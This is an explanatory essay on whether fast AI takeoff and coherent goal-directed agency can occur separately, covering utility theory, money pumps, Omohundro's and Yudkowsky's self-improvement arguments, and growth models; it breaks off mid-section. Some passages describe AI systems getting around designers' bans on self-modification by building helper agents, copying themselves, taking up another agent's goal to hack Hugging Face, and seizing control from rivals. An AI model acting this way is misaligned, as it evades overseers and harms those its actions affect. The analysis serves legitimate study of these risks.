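# Whether AI Takeoff Speed and the Onset of Coherent Agency Can Come Apart

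## Takeoff speed, coherence and how they can combine

AI takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability. People who expect a fast takeoff have often imagined a single system that reasons almost perfectly and keeps getting better at achieving one fixed goal. Those who expect a slow takeoff tend to imagine years of useful but muddled systems, strong at some tasks and very bad at others. Both views link the speed of progress to how coherently the systems pursue goals.

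Fast takeoff and early coherent agency could each occur without the other. AI capability might grow very rapidly while the systems driving that growth remain loose collections of heuristics, rules that work in familiar situations but don't follow from any overall goal. Or systems with steady goals of their own might appear early and then become more capable only gradually.

The answer matters most for the mathematical study of perfectly rational agents, which some researchers pursue in the hope of understanding powerful AI before it exists. Its relevance depends on the decisive systems, meaning the AI systems whose behaviour determines how the transition to advanced AI turns out. If those systems are far from ideal agents, the theory may describe the wrong kind of system. Researchers disagree about how much the theory is worth even if the systems do come close.

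### Takeoff speed

Takeoff speed is how much AI capability grows per unit of calendar time during takeoff. Older definitions used the takeoff's duration instead. According to the research group AI Impacts, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it lasted decades or centuries, moderate if it lasted months or years, and fast if it lasted minutes to days. Usage has since shifted, and the "fast" and "slow" views that Ajeya Cotra describes on the blog Planned Obsolescence would both be moderate by Bostrom's definitions. On the fast view, AI becomes vastly superhuman within months of automating AI research, and on the slow view, the world becomes unrecognisable within a few years.

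In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed an economic test that counts a takeoff as slow if the world economy completes a doubling over four years before it first doubles within a single year. Even a slow takeoff would be an upheaval, because an economy that doubles in four years grows by about 19 per cent a year, several times the usual rate. In a fast takeoff, the economy goes more or less straight from ordinary growth to doubling within a year.

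The test is a useful historical example of what "slow" has meant, but it measures output, which can lag behind capability. On the fast view that Cotra describes, software improves rapidly while physical technology hardly improves, and the factories and new materials come afterwards. Someone watching only world output would then miss the period when capability grew fastest.

In a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson defines takeoff more closely in terms of capability, as the time from AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. Scott Alexander, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives Davidson's estimate as about three years, with significantly superhuman AI within a year after that. Davidson's curve has no sudden jump, and people used to call such a takeoff slow for that reason.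 Alexander now regards the label as a mistake, because a takeoff can pass through every intermediate level of ability and still spend only weeks at each.

### Ideal agents

An expected utility maximizer is an agent that assigns every outcome a number, using one fixed utility function, and always picks the action with the highest probability-weighted average of those numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Expected Utility* illustrates the rule with an umbrella. Rain has a probability of 0.6. Staying dry but carrying the umbrella is worth 5, getting wet 0, and walking dry with free hands 10. Taking the umbrella yields 5 whatever the weather, while leaving it yields 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the maximizer takes it. If the values were instead 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes would keep the same order, but leaving the umbrella at home would win by 4.4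 to 4. The function has to be fixed because an agent whose values changed from the first set to the second would reverse its decision while still ranking the outcomes the same way.

An agent can be called a maximizer even if nobody has found utilities inside it. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that an agent chooses as if it were maximizing the expected value of some utility function if its preferences among gambles meet certain conditions. The encyclopedia's entry on rivals to expected utility theory, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), lists four. The agent can compare any two gambles. If it ranks A at least as high as B and B at least as high as C, it ranks A at least as high as C. If B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good to the agent as B. Mixing the same third gamble into A and B, at the same odds, never changes which of the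 two it prefers. Philosophers disagree about whether the utility function stands for anything real, such as strength of desire, or merely summarizes the agent's choices. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, Bales examines an argument, inspired by Steve Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky, for expecting advanced AI to behave as if it maximized expected utility.

Idealized agent theory is the mathematical study of how agents that are perfectly rational, or close to it, reason, choose and build successors. Its best-known model is AIXI, devised by Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every computer program that could be producing what it observes. It gives a program of length ℓ bits a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so that simpler worlds count for more, and then picks the action with the highest weighted total of future reward, assuming that it will also act optimally later. AIXI is uncomputable, so no real computer could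 run it. It is also modeled as separate from the world it acts on. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examines a problem this causes, which is that AIXI treats its own policy as something no event in the world could overwrite, whereas a real AI runs on hardware that people can alter or unplug.

Much of the later work treats the agent as part of its world. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes four difficulties for such an agent. It has to choose among actions even though its choice is itself a fact about the world, and it has to model a world larger than itself. It may want to build a more intelligent successor that still serves its goals. It also has to stop its own parts from working against it or one another. The successor problem comes up at every step of a takeoff in which AI designs better AI. The paper treats being "one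 unified agent" as something a system has to achieve, so the theory aims for unity without assuming that powerful systems will have it.

### Three senses of coherence

Coherence is the degree to which a system's behaviour fits the pursuit of one stable set of goals. Behaviour can fall short of this in different ways, and people who argue about whether AI is coherent are sometimes talking about different failures.

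The narrowest sense of coherence is preference consistency, which means that a system's choices do not contradict one another. For example, a travel assistant offered two options at a time might pick the train over the plane, the plane over the coach, and the coach over the train. If each change of booking costs a small fee, the assistant can keep switching until it has its original ticket back and less money. Its choices violate transitivity, the second of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, so no utility function fits them.

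Coherence can also mean pursuing the same goal across runs and throughout long tasks. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on AI agents that work over many steps, calls an agent coherent if its actions stay consistent with a single evolving picture of the goal and the plan for reaching it. By this definition, an agent loses coherence if it forgets an earlier decision or drifts towards another goal without noticing, but not if it changes its plan because it learned something new.

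Comparing runs needs a different test. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) put the same question to a model many times. When they asked Anthropic's Sonnet 4 about its own disconnection, it responded differently in nearly every sample. To measure this inconsistency, they split a model's error into squared bias, which reflects mistakes the model repeats, and variance, which reflects the scatter between runs. Error incoherence is variance divided by total error, so a model that always gives the same wrong answer scores 0, and one whose errors are all scatter scores 1.

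Error incoherence is the share of total error that comes from variance, so it can rise while a model improves. If squared bias is 0.1 and variance is 0.3, total error is 0.4 and error incoherence is 75 per cent. A better model with a squared bias of 0.02 and a variance of 0.18 has half the total error, but its error incoherence is 90 per cent. The measure is also a limited guide to goals. It can be used only where there is a right answer, and it is calculated from results, not aims, so two runs that aim at the same thing and miss it in different ways count as incoherent.

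The remaining sense is unity across copies or components. A unified agent is a single system, or a set of copies and parts, that acts on one shared set of goals. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a householder who lets an AI agent speed up the home internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself, which consult and direct models from other companies. It is unclear whether the original and its copies are one agent or eighteen. They start out identical, but each copy has its own task and memory, and Arbel and colleagues note that the members of such a group may share all their goals, compete, or do some of both. The same question arises inside a single system. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that wants to save the world and sets up a sub-agent to make money. The sub-agent then proposes plans that would make a great deal of money but destroy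 the world.

A system can have one kind of coherence and lack another. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) reports that larger models have more consistent preferences, but that current models do not keep a stable persona (the character a model presents to its users) over long conversations and long tasks. A model could therefore pass a test of pairwise choices and still drift from its assignment hours later. Conversely, the travel assistant might keep to its purpose through a month of booking trips and still have circular preferences about trains and coaches. A thousand copies of it would agree with one another because they would all have the same circular preferences.

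Copies can share goals without sharing beliefs, which further complicates the idea of unity. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), in discussing what counts as a single AI individual, notes that simultaneous instances of one persona can hold contradictory beliefs. Two copies that want the same result may therefore undo each other's work. Separate agents, meanwhile, can temporarily adopt a common goal. *Math for AI safety* (2026) recounts a July 2026 incident in which hundreds of AI agents took up the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The goal came from another AI agent, not a human. The agents had something like unity during that episode, but we would need more evidence to show that any of them would have kept the goal in its next task.

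### Four combinations

Takeoff can be fast or slow, and coherence can come early or late. Coherence is early if it comes before AI reaches decisive capability, the level at which its behaviour settles the outcome, and late if it comes after that point or never. Coherence here is the demanding kind, in which a system and its copies pursue one goal across runs and long tasks.

| | Early coherence | Late coherence |
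|---|---|---|
| **Fast takeoff** | One agent with a lasting goal designs its own successors and leaves every rival behind within months. | Swarms of specialised tools and short-lived agents automate AI research, and capability soars with no lasting goal behind it. |
| **Slow takeoff** | Agents with steady long-term goals work alongside people for years while they are still no better than people at most things. | Muddled systems improve year by year, and people patch the failures as they come. |

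People who link speed to agency usually expect either a fast takeoff with early coherence, in which a single agent improves quickly, or a slow takeoff with late coherence, in which incoherent systems improve gradually. The other two combinations need separate arguments. Eric Drexler's picture of advanced AI as a collection of services is one version of a fast takeoff with late coherence. Anyone arguing for a slow takeoff with early coherence has to explain why a system of modest ability would have a lasting goal at all.

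Coherence may not arrive at a single moment, although "early" and "late" suggest that it does. *Math for AI safety* treats agency as a matter of degree, and every sense of coherence above is also a matter of degree. Dating the onset of coherence therefore requires choosing a threshold, such as the point at which an agent keeps to its goal through a month of unsupervised work. Two people who agree about every measurement could still choose different thresholds and place the onset years apart.

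### Rates, levels and dates

Takeoff speed is how fast AI capability grows. Coherence could begin at a certain level of capability or on a certain date, and which of these is right determines how a faster takeoff affects the period when AI is already decisive but not yet coherent.

Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that AI must improve by 10 doublings from today's level, on any chosen scale, to reach decisive capability and by 14 to become coherent. At one doubling a year, AI becomes decisive in year 10 and coherent in year 14, so it is decisive but not yet coherent for four years. At one doubling a month, that period lasts only four months, from month 10 to month 14. In general, a gap of *d* doublings at *g* doublings a year lasts *d*/*g* years. Faster progress shortens the gap but cannot change which threshold AI reaches first. If coherence required only 8 doublings, it would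 come first at either pace.

A short gap can still be harmful. Capability grows sixteenfold between the tenth and fourteenth doublings whether that takes four years or four months. The systems may settle just as much in four months, and people would have less time to notice and respond.

Now suppose that coherence depends on elapsed time. Systems become coherent only after two more years of real-world selection from the day they become decisive, as customers drop the agents that lose track of their tasks and developers build on those that remain. At one doubling a year, incoherent systems gain two more doublings in that time, and coherence arrives at the twelfth. At one doubling a month, they gain 24, and coherence arrives at the thirty-fourth. By then, systems that are still incoherent have nearly 17 million times the capability needed to be decisive. At *g* doublings a year, a wait of *t*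 years adds *g* × *t* doublings, so under this assumption a faster takeoff makes incoherent systems more capable before coherence arrives.

There are reasons to expect the onset of coherence to depend on both capability and calendar time. If coherence comes with the ability to inspect and rewrite one's own reasoning, it should appear at a certain level of capability. Market selection seems to depend more on time. Arbel and colleagues propose that the law let AI systems run a special kind of company, and they expect competition to favour companies that pursue a coherent set of goals, since badly run ones would run out of money and computing power. That process takes time, but companies run by AI might make and lose money much faster than human firms do, in which case the two years in the illustration would shrink as capability grew.

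The onset of coherence can also depend on engineering. Chen and colleagues find that the software that runs a model's tools and stores its notes often limits how long a task the model can finish, and that the same model completes longer tasks with better software. An agent could therefore become able to hold a goal for weeks without any change to the underlying model. Developers also deliberately train for some kinds of coherence. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* describes training that makes a model behave the same way across prompts that differ only in an irrelevant detail. When developers set out to build coherence, its onset depends partly on when they decide to try, so neither a capability level nor a fixed number of years would predict it well.

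## Arguments that rapid self-improvement produces coherent agents

Steve Omohundro, whose company was trying to build self-improving AI, argued in 2007 and 2008 that self-improvement produces coherence without developers having to build it deliberately. On this view, a system that can rewrite itself will find and fix the ways it wastes resources, and a system with nothing left to fix is an expected utility maximizer. If he is right, anyone who expects self-improvement to drive a fast takeoff has a reason to expect something close to an ideal agent at the end of it. If developers do have to build coherence deliberately, its timing will depend on when they do so and have little to do with takeoff speed.

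### Finding and removing losses

*AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009), the transcript of a March 2008 talk, starts with any system that has a goal and picks the actions most likely to achieve it. The goal can be as simple as winning at chess, and the system can be a neural network, a theorem prover or anything else. A capable system could change its own software or hardware. A faster algorithm would help it for the rest of its existence, so it has an unusually strong reason to look for one. A harmful change would do damage for just as long, so the system also has reason to study itself carefully before changing anything.

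A system looking for ways to improve itself would find what Omohundro, in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (September 2007), calls vulnerabilities. He uses the word for anything that uses up a system's resources with no benefit by the system's own standards. Those resources are space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do useful work), which every computation and physical task needs.

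The simplest vulnerability is a circular preference like the travel assistant's. Omohundro's example is a driver who wastes time and energy circling three Californian cities because of such a preference. Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, a page on a website where Eliezer Yudkowsky set out many of his arguments about AI, adds taxi fares. The agent in this version prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco, and Berkeley to San Jose, and it will pay 50 dollars for each ride to a city it likes better. If it starts in Berkeley, three rides bring it back there 150 dollars poorer. Its preferences haven't changed, so it will keep going around until it can't pay for another ride.

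This is a money pump, a series of trades that each look good to the agent but together leave it worse off. The result counts as a loss only because the agent values money consistently while its preferences about cities go in a circle.

An agent that can edit itself could stop the pump by reversing any one of the three preferences. If it came to prefer San Jose to Berkeley, it would rank San Jose first and stay there. Reversing either of the other two preferences would put Berkeley or San Francisco first. The argument gives no reason to expect one repair over another. Two copies that repaired themselves separately could therefore both have consistent preferences but want to be in different cities, so they would not form a unified agent.

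An agent can also lose money through its preferences between gambles. Suppose it prefers a certain 1 million dollars to a 90 per cent chance of 5 million, but prefers a 9 per cent chance of 5 million to a 10 per cent chance of 1 million. Most people in experiments choose this way. Let u(1) and u(5) be the utilities of the two prizes, and let winning nothing have utility 0. The first preference requires u(1) > 0.9 × u(5). The second requires 0.09 × u(5) > 0.1 × u(1), or 0.9 × u(5) > u(1), so no utility function satisfies both.

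Yudkowsky's page shows how to exploit this so that the agent always ends up poorer than if it had never switched. The agent starts with the 10 per cent chance of 1 million, which pays if two ten-sided dice give a number from 90 to 99. It pays a cent to switch to the 9 per cent chance of 5 million, which pays on 91 to 99. The first die then settles the tens digit. If it is a 9, the agent is choosing between a certain 1 million and a 90 per cent chance of 5 million, so it pays another cent to switch back and holds its original gamble, two cents poorer. If it is any other number, the agent wins nothing on either gamble and has lost a cent.

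Omohundro concludes that an agent with no such losses, in its choices or in the bets its beliefs lead it to accept, must behave as a rational economic agent, with a utility function for its goals and probabilities for its beliefs. Competition also pushes agents toward rationality, because rivals exploit irrational habits and evolution or the market then selects against whoever has them. But this only corrects behavior in situations that actually come up. Omohundro recalls a bird that spent a month attacking its reflection in a car bumper, something its ancestors had never encountered. A system that can inspect its own design could look for losses in situations it has never faced.

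Omohundro (2008) limits this step to cases where removing the irrationality would not take too many resources. Finding every inconsistency in a large system takes computation, and the search stops being worthwhile once the next repair would use more resources than it saves. He therefore predicts that self-improving systems will try to approximate rational economic behaviour.

Omohundro needs a further step to get from consistent preferences to a lasting goal. A system that can look ahead will realize that its later versions will also modify themselves. To keep them serving its present goals, it should write those goals down explicitly and protect them. Otherwise, an agent that loves books might one day acquire the goal of burning them. Omohundro allows three exceptions. A system might have a strange utility function that refers to its own stored contents, or it might delete parts of a very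 large utility function to save space. In the third, more realistic case, an agent in a conflict might deliberately give itself a taste for revenge and let its opponent know, which makes its threat credible.

Unity among a system's parts gets less attention. Omohundro observes that a system can be irrational as a whole when its parts pursue aims that are sensible locally but conflict with each other. A self-improving system would shift resources between its parts until a little extra would do equal good in each. Comparing those benefits requires one utility function for the whole system, which a loose collection of parts doesn't have.

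Omohundro also thinks that forbidding self-modification would not stop the process. An intelligent system that stood to gain from changing itself would try to get around any barrier. If its designers denied it access to its own code, or gave it an aversion to editing that code, it could build a separate agent to do the forbidden computation.

### Yudkowsky's two routes

Yudkowsky's version does not require the AI to make the repairs itself. Arbital's *Relevant powerful agents will be highly optimized* describes two routes to the same result. In the first, an AI powerful enough to affect human survival will already have gone through strong and general optimization, because the practical ways of making powerful AI involve a lot of it. In the second, a powerful AI that had somehow escaped this optimization would then optimize itself.

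Optimization pressure here includes any process that removes behaviour that scores worse on some measure. Training might reward an agent for skipping the taxi rides, or its programmers might modify it to avoid paying for them. Neither requires anyone to know about expected utility, because the wasted 150 dollars is reason enough to remove the behaviour.

The predicted agents would seem coherent to people but would not be perfectly coherent, because that would take more computation than any real agent has. For example, an agent might give a theorem a probability of 40 per cent, then think of a lemma that would help to prove it and give the theorem and lemma together 60 per cent. This is inconsistent, since the theorem and lemma together cannot be more probable than the theorem alone. Yudkowsky expects even advanced agents to make mistakes like this, but he argues that people will not be able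 to predict any large inconsistency in advance, because the agent can also find and fix whatever people can easily work out.

Yudkowsky describes an exception, in which developers get a powerful AI by running known algorithms on a vast amount of computing power and then keep it from modifying itself or creating other agents. He thinks the second step would be harder, since it requires controlling what a powerful system does.

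Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind today's chatbots, loosely fit the first half of that exception, because developers got much of their power by applying more computation to known methods. Training is itself an optimization process, but its first and largest stage rewards a model for predicting human text. People's preferences are often inconsistent, so a model that accurately reproduces those inconsistencies will score well. Arbital allows for cases like this, where the optimization that makes a system powerful reliably fails to remove some form of incoherence. For that incoherence to last, the finished system must also leave it in place when it modifies itself.

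An agent may also keep inconsistencies that cause it no loss. For example, it might have circular preferences about three colours of wallpaper but never pay to redecorate. Neither the agent nor its developers would then have a reason to use even a little computation to fix the problem. Yudkowsky also allows that something better than probability theory and decision theory may exist, and that the argument may not apply to some designs.

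### What the theorems leave open

Rohin Shah's *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* argues that being an expected utility maximizer rules out much less than it seems to. Any sequence of actions maximizes some utility function, such as one that assigns 1 to that sequence and 0 to every other. By this standard, even the taxi passenger who pays 150 dollars to ride in a circle is coherent, if that is their favourite thing to do. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* points out that if coherence arguments exclude no behaviour, they do not exclude behaviour that serves no goal in the ordinary sense.

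Ronny Fernandez, in *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, calls that argument technically sound but thinks it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Katja Grace replies more fully in AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. She grants that a creature that twitches at random may count as maximizing some utility function, but argues that a creature that already cares about things does best by giving them consistent values and maximizing the total. Coherence arguments would then push such creatures to pursue their goals more effectively. Her reply needs a premise about what the system cares about, and no theorem supplies one. Developers may make such a premise true, since they often train AI to get results and pay little attention to how it gets them.

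In a 2019 essay, the AI researcher Richard Ngo raised the related difficulty that coherence is ill-defined for real behaviour. The taxi passenger's choices are inconsistent only if Berkeley before the trip and Berkeley after it count as the same option. If an option includes the time and everything that has happened so far, no agent faces the same choice twice, so none can go in circles. If it includes neither, someone who goes from home to the office, then to a restaurant and back home looks irrational. An observer has to decide which differences matter to the agent before calling it incoherent.

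In 2021, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed an agent whose sense of honour makes it turn down money. A rule such as honour may help an agent reach its goals even if the agent doesn't know why. Yudkowsky suggested that people who doubt expected utility should take choices that supposedly violate it and work out, a few dozen times, how to extract money from whoever makes them. This exercise makes coherence testable when the agent's valuation of money is stable and known, but it is much less useful when the value the agent places on money also changes over time.

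In *There are no coherence theorems*, Elliott Thornley (2023) disputes a different premise, that any agent that is not an expected utility maximizer is liable to choose something worse by its own standards. Thornley examines the theorems people cite for this premise and finds that none of them proves it. Losses do not appear in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, for instance. Its first condition, completeness, requires that for any two gambles, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.

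An agent can lack a preference between two options without being indifferent between them. Thornley's example is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If the agent were exactly indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make the agent prefer the egg. If the agent still has no preference after the dollar is added, it has a preferential gap, and no utility function represents its preferences.

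An agent with a gap in its preferences can lose money by trading, but it doesn't have to. If it trades the egg for the album, then the album for the egg minus a dollar, it ends up a dollar down. It has no preference against either trade, but its preferences don't force it to make both. It can follow a policy of never choosing anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. After giving up the egg, it refuses the egg minus a dollar and keeps the album. Thornley shows that this policy protects it from every money pump of this type. The policy also never requires the agent to act against its preferences, provided they are transitive and the agent knows what offers are coming and can plan for them.

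In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) defends all of the conditions, including completeness, as requirements of rationality. Thornley replies that the money pump for completeness fails against an agent with the policy, and that Gustafsson's pumps for the other conditions assume completeness. *Let's look for coherence theorems* restates the disputed claim more precisely and proves it false in general. Omohundro (2007) made the original argument in *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence*, where he set out to derive expected utility maximization from the absence of vulnerabilities, but according to Thornley he ignored completeness.

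This objection weakens the prediction about where self-improvement ends. A preferential gap departs from expected utility but need not make the agent worse off, so a system that looks for losses to eliminate could leave it in place indefinitely. However, Thornley's policy requires the agent to remember what it has turned down. This matters for AI because a system that forgets its earlier choices, or whose copies don't share a record of them, could still trade the egg away, accept it back minus a dollar and end up worse off. An agent with preferential gaps therefore needs some coherence across long tasks to avoid being money-pumped.

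*AI prediction case study 5* criticizes Omohundro's argument because the theorems, even if sound, show only which agents are open to exploitation, not that those agents will be driven to change themselves. David Krueger, in *Let's talk about "Convergent Rationality"*, thinks Omohundro assumes an AI that is already fairly rational. An image classifier may waste resources, but it has no plans that the waste disrupts and never considers changing its own code. Self-improvement may explain how a partly coherent agent becomes more coherent without explaining how that agent arose.

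### Where speed enters

Omohundro's argument does not depend on how long the repairs take. Suppose a system begins with 64 wasteful inconsistencies, and each round of revision halves the number and adds the same amount of capability. After six rounds, one inconsistency is left. A system that revises itself every month reaches this point in six months and one that does so every year takes six years, but both end up equally consistent and equally capable. Coherence depends on how much optimization a system goes through and how many kinds of behaviour it affects. A fast takeoff would make coherence more likely only if it involved more self-revision, or more thorough self-revision, than a slow takeoff to the same level of capability.

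Yudkowsky's first route further weakens the link between takeoff speed and coherence. If ordinary training and selection already make powerful agents coherent, we should expect early coherence in both slow and fast takeoffs. The more kinds of optimization the argument covers, the less it matters whether AI is improving itself quickly.

The second route applies to some takeoffs more than others, depending on their mechanism. One agent might rewrite itself repeatedly to serve its own goals, or many models might write code and run experiments for a laboratory, which then trains the next model. Both are recursive self-improvement, but in the laboratory the developers' measures determine which losses get repaired, so a model with circular preferences will pass if it writes excellent code. Speed could even make coherence less likely there, because an inconsistency that shows up only after months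 of use may go unnoticed if a successor arrives every few weeks.

Yudkowsky is closely associated with the ideas of recursive self-improvement and consequentialism, which here means choosing actions for their expected outcomes. In their 2021 exchange, he and Ngo discussed whether he had been wrong about both in a similar way. Yudkowsky called them "very different notions" and saw little conceptual connection between them beyond their place in a larger view of how minds work. He also thought consequentialism was much simpler.

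Ngo's worry came from the recent progress of deep learning. Yudkowsky had once relied on self-improvement to argue, against the economist Robin Hanson, that AI could advance quickly, but deep learning then advanced rapidly without it. Yudkowsky accepted this, saying that throwing 10,000 TPUs (Google's AI chips) at a problem and getting results was "just a way of getting powerful capabilities without RSI" (recursive self-improvement). He maintained that his older argument was still sound as an account of how AI, once advanced enough, would go far beyond human ability. He had not meant it to explain how AI would reach the human level.

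Ngo's wider argument was that someone in 2008 who knew a surprising revolution in AI was coming should have put less trust in self-improvement as the key to understanding AI, even without knowing what the revolution would be. He thought the same might be true of consequentialism now. Yudkowsky agreed that another surprise was quite possible but saw no reason to expect it to undermine consequentialism in particular. They largely agree on the narrower point that deep learning showed capability can grow fast without an agent rewriting itself. Omohundro's argument does not apply to such growth until some system starts rewriting itself.

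### One cause for both

Speed and coherence could still arrive together if something else produced both. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, develops this idea most fully in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He expects that LLMs will fall short of superintelligence and that a different design, modelled on how the human brain learns, will reach it. His evidence that such a design exists is the human cortex, a fairly uniform learning system. With the same basic brain, people went from living on the savannah to building rockets.

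Byrnes thinks the new design will look unimpressive until it is almost finished. He guesses that getting from the first version that seems relevant to human-level AI to superintelligence will take between 0 and 30 person-years of research, compared with millions in the scenario *AI 2027*. That would take at most about two years, and a single training run might reach both milestones in the same week. Training could need as little as one gaming graphics card. None of this requires recursive self-improvement. Byrnes expects AI to become good at AI research through the same general competence that makes it good at everything else, and he expects the sharpest part of the takeoff to be over by then.

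The same design would pursue goals strongly because of how it learns. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes argues that an LLM produces each step of a successful plan almost entirely because a person would have written something similar. In his rough figures for a hard mathematical proof, an untrained model has a probability of 10^(−50) of producing it, which rises to 0.1 per cent after training on text and to 30 per cent after all the later training. Imitation therefore accounts for 47 of about 49.5 factors of ten, or 95 per cent of the improvement on a logarithmic scale. A brain-like AI would have no imitation stage. It would build its behaviour from scratch by reinforcement learning, in which rewards strengthen whatever led to them, so each step would belong to a plan it carries out to get a result.

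This would link a fast takeoff to one sense of coherence, the pursuit of goals through long tasks, but the link to the other senses is weaker. Byrnes cites the human brain as proof that the design can work, yet people have circular preferences and inconsistent attitudes to gambles. Byrnes also expects a brain-like AI to keep learning as it operates, so its motives may shift as it encounters new options and new ways of seeing its situation, and it could become single-minded about a goal it did not care about a month earlier.

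Byrnes also does not expect a superintelligence to care only about outcomes. People can want to be good friends and apply all their intelligence to that, and he thinks a superintelligence could have similar preferences. He argues that competition need not eliminate these preferences, because an AI could take control and shut out its rivals without being a pure consequentialist. He also objects to treating optimization pressure as a force that acts on a superintelligence from outside, since it would optimize what it wanted to optimize. These arguments count against Yudkowsky's second route, though one reader commented under *Foom & Doom 2* that Yudkowsky may never have claimed that an AI's preferences would all be about outcomes.

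The forecast of a sudden jump is the most doubtful part of the argument. Developers might well find a weaker version of the new design first and combine it with LLMs, which would spread the gains over a longer period. Byrnes answers that a gradual takeoff needs a bottleneck that allows impressive results but holds back superintelligence, and he cannot see what it would be. He assumes without argument that LLMs will fall short and remain research tools comparable to a software library, and he grants that he could be wrong about this.

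Byrnes allows that LLMs could come to pursue goals more strongly. Developers increasingly train them by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, which rewards success however the model achieves it. Byrnes says that if this training grew to outweigh imitation, his worries about brain-like AI would begin to apply to LLMs too. That shift could take a decade as easily as a year. Capability and the pursuit of goals would then rise together because reinforcement learning increased both, but the takeoff could still be slow.

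## Models and scenarios of fast takeoff without a unified agent

The self-modification argument starts with a system that improves itself to reach a goal. Mathematical models of fast takeoff start more simply, with a supply of AI labour that makes AI better and thereby increases itself. This labour need not come from a single agent, or from anything with a goal of its own.

### How AI labour could multiply

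Economists have long modelled technology as something that researchers produce, and Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, applies one of their equations to AI. It comes from a 1995 paper by Charles Jones. If L is the number of researchers and A is the level of technology, then

growth of A per unit of time = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β),

where δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is.

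The exponent λ accounts for duplicated effort. If λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress, but if λ = 0.5, it raises the rate by only about 41 per cent, because people working at the same time repeat one another's work or struggle to coordinate. The exponent β reflects how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β = 0.5, a fixed group of researchers who have made their technology four times as good will improve it at half the annual percentage rate they achieved at the start.

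To apply this to AI, let A be computational efficiency, the amount of work AI can do with a given amount of computing power. Once AI can do research as well as people can, the supply of research labour is computing power multiplied by efficiency, or C × A. Putting C × A in place of L gives

growth of A per unit of time = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β).

The extra λ in the exponent comes from the feedback loop, since more efficient AI amounts to more researchers. If λ is greater than β, the exponent is above 1 and A grows by a larger percentage each year. A grows exponentially if λ equals β, and slower than exponentially if λ is less than β.

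Suppose that λ is 1, β is 0.5, computing power is fixed and the constants multiply to 1. A then grows at a rate of A^1.5. If A starts at 1, it equals 1/(1 − t/2)² at time t, so it reaches 4 at t = 1 and 100 at t = 1.8, and grows without bound as t approaches 2. A fixed group of human researchers who started at the same pace would reach only 4 by t = 2. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects AI to become infinitely efficient. The curve is meant to describe growth before some limit takes hold, which could still include a very large rise in capability.

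Jones wrote the equation for economies of human researchers, who want different things and often disagree. It includes the amount of labour, the state of technology and the difficulty of progress, but not goals. The predicted growth is therefore the same whether the labour comes from one unified agent or from millions of short-lived programs, provided they get the same amount done.

Ord points out that this kind of model describes an efficiency explosion, or a labour explosion, and leaves out growth in intelligence itself. In the simplest case, the number of AI researchers keeps growing while each stays as able as before. That could multiply systems with circular preferences or drifting goals without making any of them more coherent. Ord regards the model as something of a lower bound, because AI could also research how to become more intelligent, and there is still no proper model of that.

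### The time each generation takes

The equation treats progress as continuous, but AI developers build one system and then use it to help build the next. Ord calls the length of each cycle the generation time and shows that it changes the result. If the improvements in the example arrive in rounds half a time unit long, A is only about 8.8 at time 2. A keeps accelerating after that, but it is finite at every date because a finite number of finite improvements cannot add up to infinity.

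For growth to become unbounded by some date, the rounds of improvement must shorten fast enough for infinitely many to fit before it. Ray Solomonoff described such a case in 1985. Suppose AI researchers take two years to double computing speed and then work twice as fast. The next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months, so all the doublings, including the first, fit into four years. If the rounds instead lasted a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, their total length would grow without limit and no such date would exist.

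Ord doubts that generation times can get close to zero. A successor to today's most advanced chip-making technology takes decades to design, and better training for a new model takes months. The software around a model can change in seconds, but those changes bring limited gains while the model itself stays the same. Ord therefore finds it plausible that AI progress would speed up as generation times fall, settle into much faster exponential growth once they stop falling, and eventually level off. This could still be a very fast takeoff, since even a steady tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress each year.

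Idealized agent theory may not describe the systems a fast takeoff produces if growth stops early. Ord warns that people sometimes assume an intelligence explosion would continue to the limits of intelligence itself, and then model the result as omniscient or perfectly rational. It could stop much earlier, perhaps at the limits of silicon chips, neural networks or training data, or because of some weakness in the AI that started it. A fast takeoff could therefore end with systems that are far more capable than people but still far from ideally rational.

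How independent capability seems to be of coherence also depends on what A measures. Efficiency doesn't include coherence. The research organisation METR instead measures capability by the length of the tasks that AI can complete, which Ord likens to an engineer's mean time between failures. A system that lost track of its goal after an hour would score badly, so rapid growth on this measure would include some growth in coherence across long tasks, but only tasks like those in the test. According to Ord, even an infinite score would show only perfect reliability on such tasks, and the system might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning.

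### Estimates and bottlenecks

Whether λ is greater than β is an empirical question. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reviews what is known. It uses the returns to research effort, r, which is λ divided by β. Ord uses the same letter for a different quantity, the exponent 1 + λ − β. Both pass 1 when λ equals β, but in the example above, Chan and colleagues' r would be 2 and Ord's would be 1.5.

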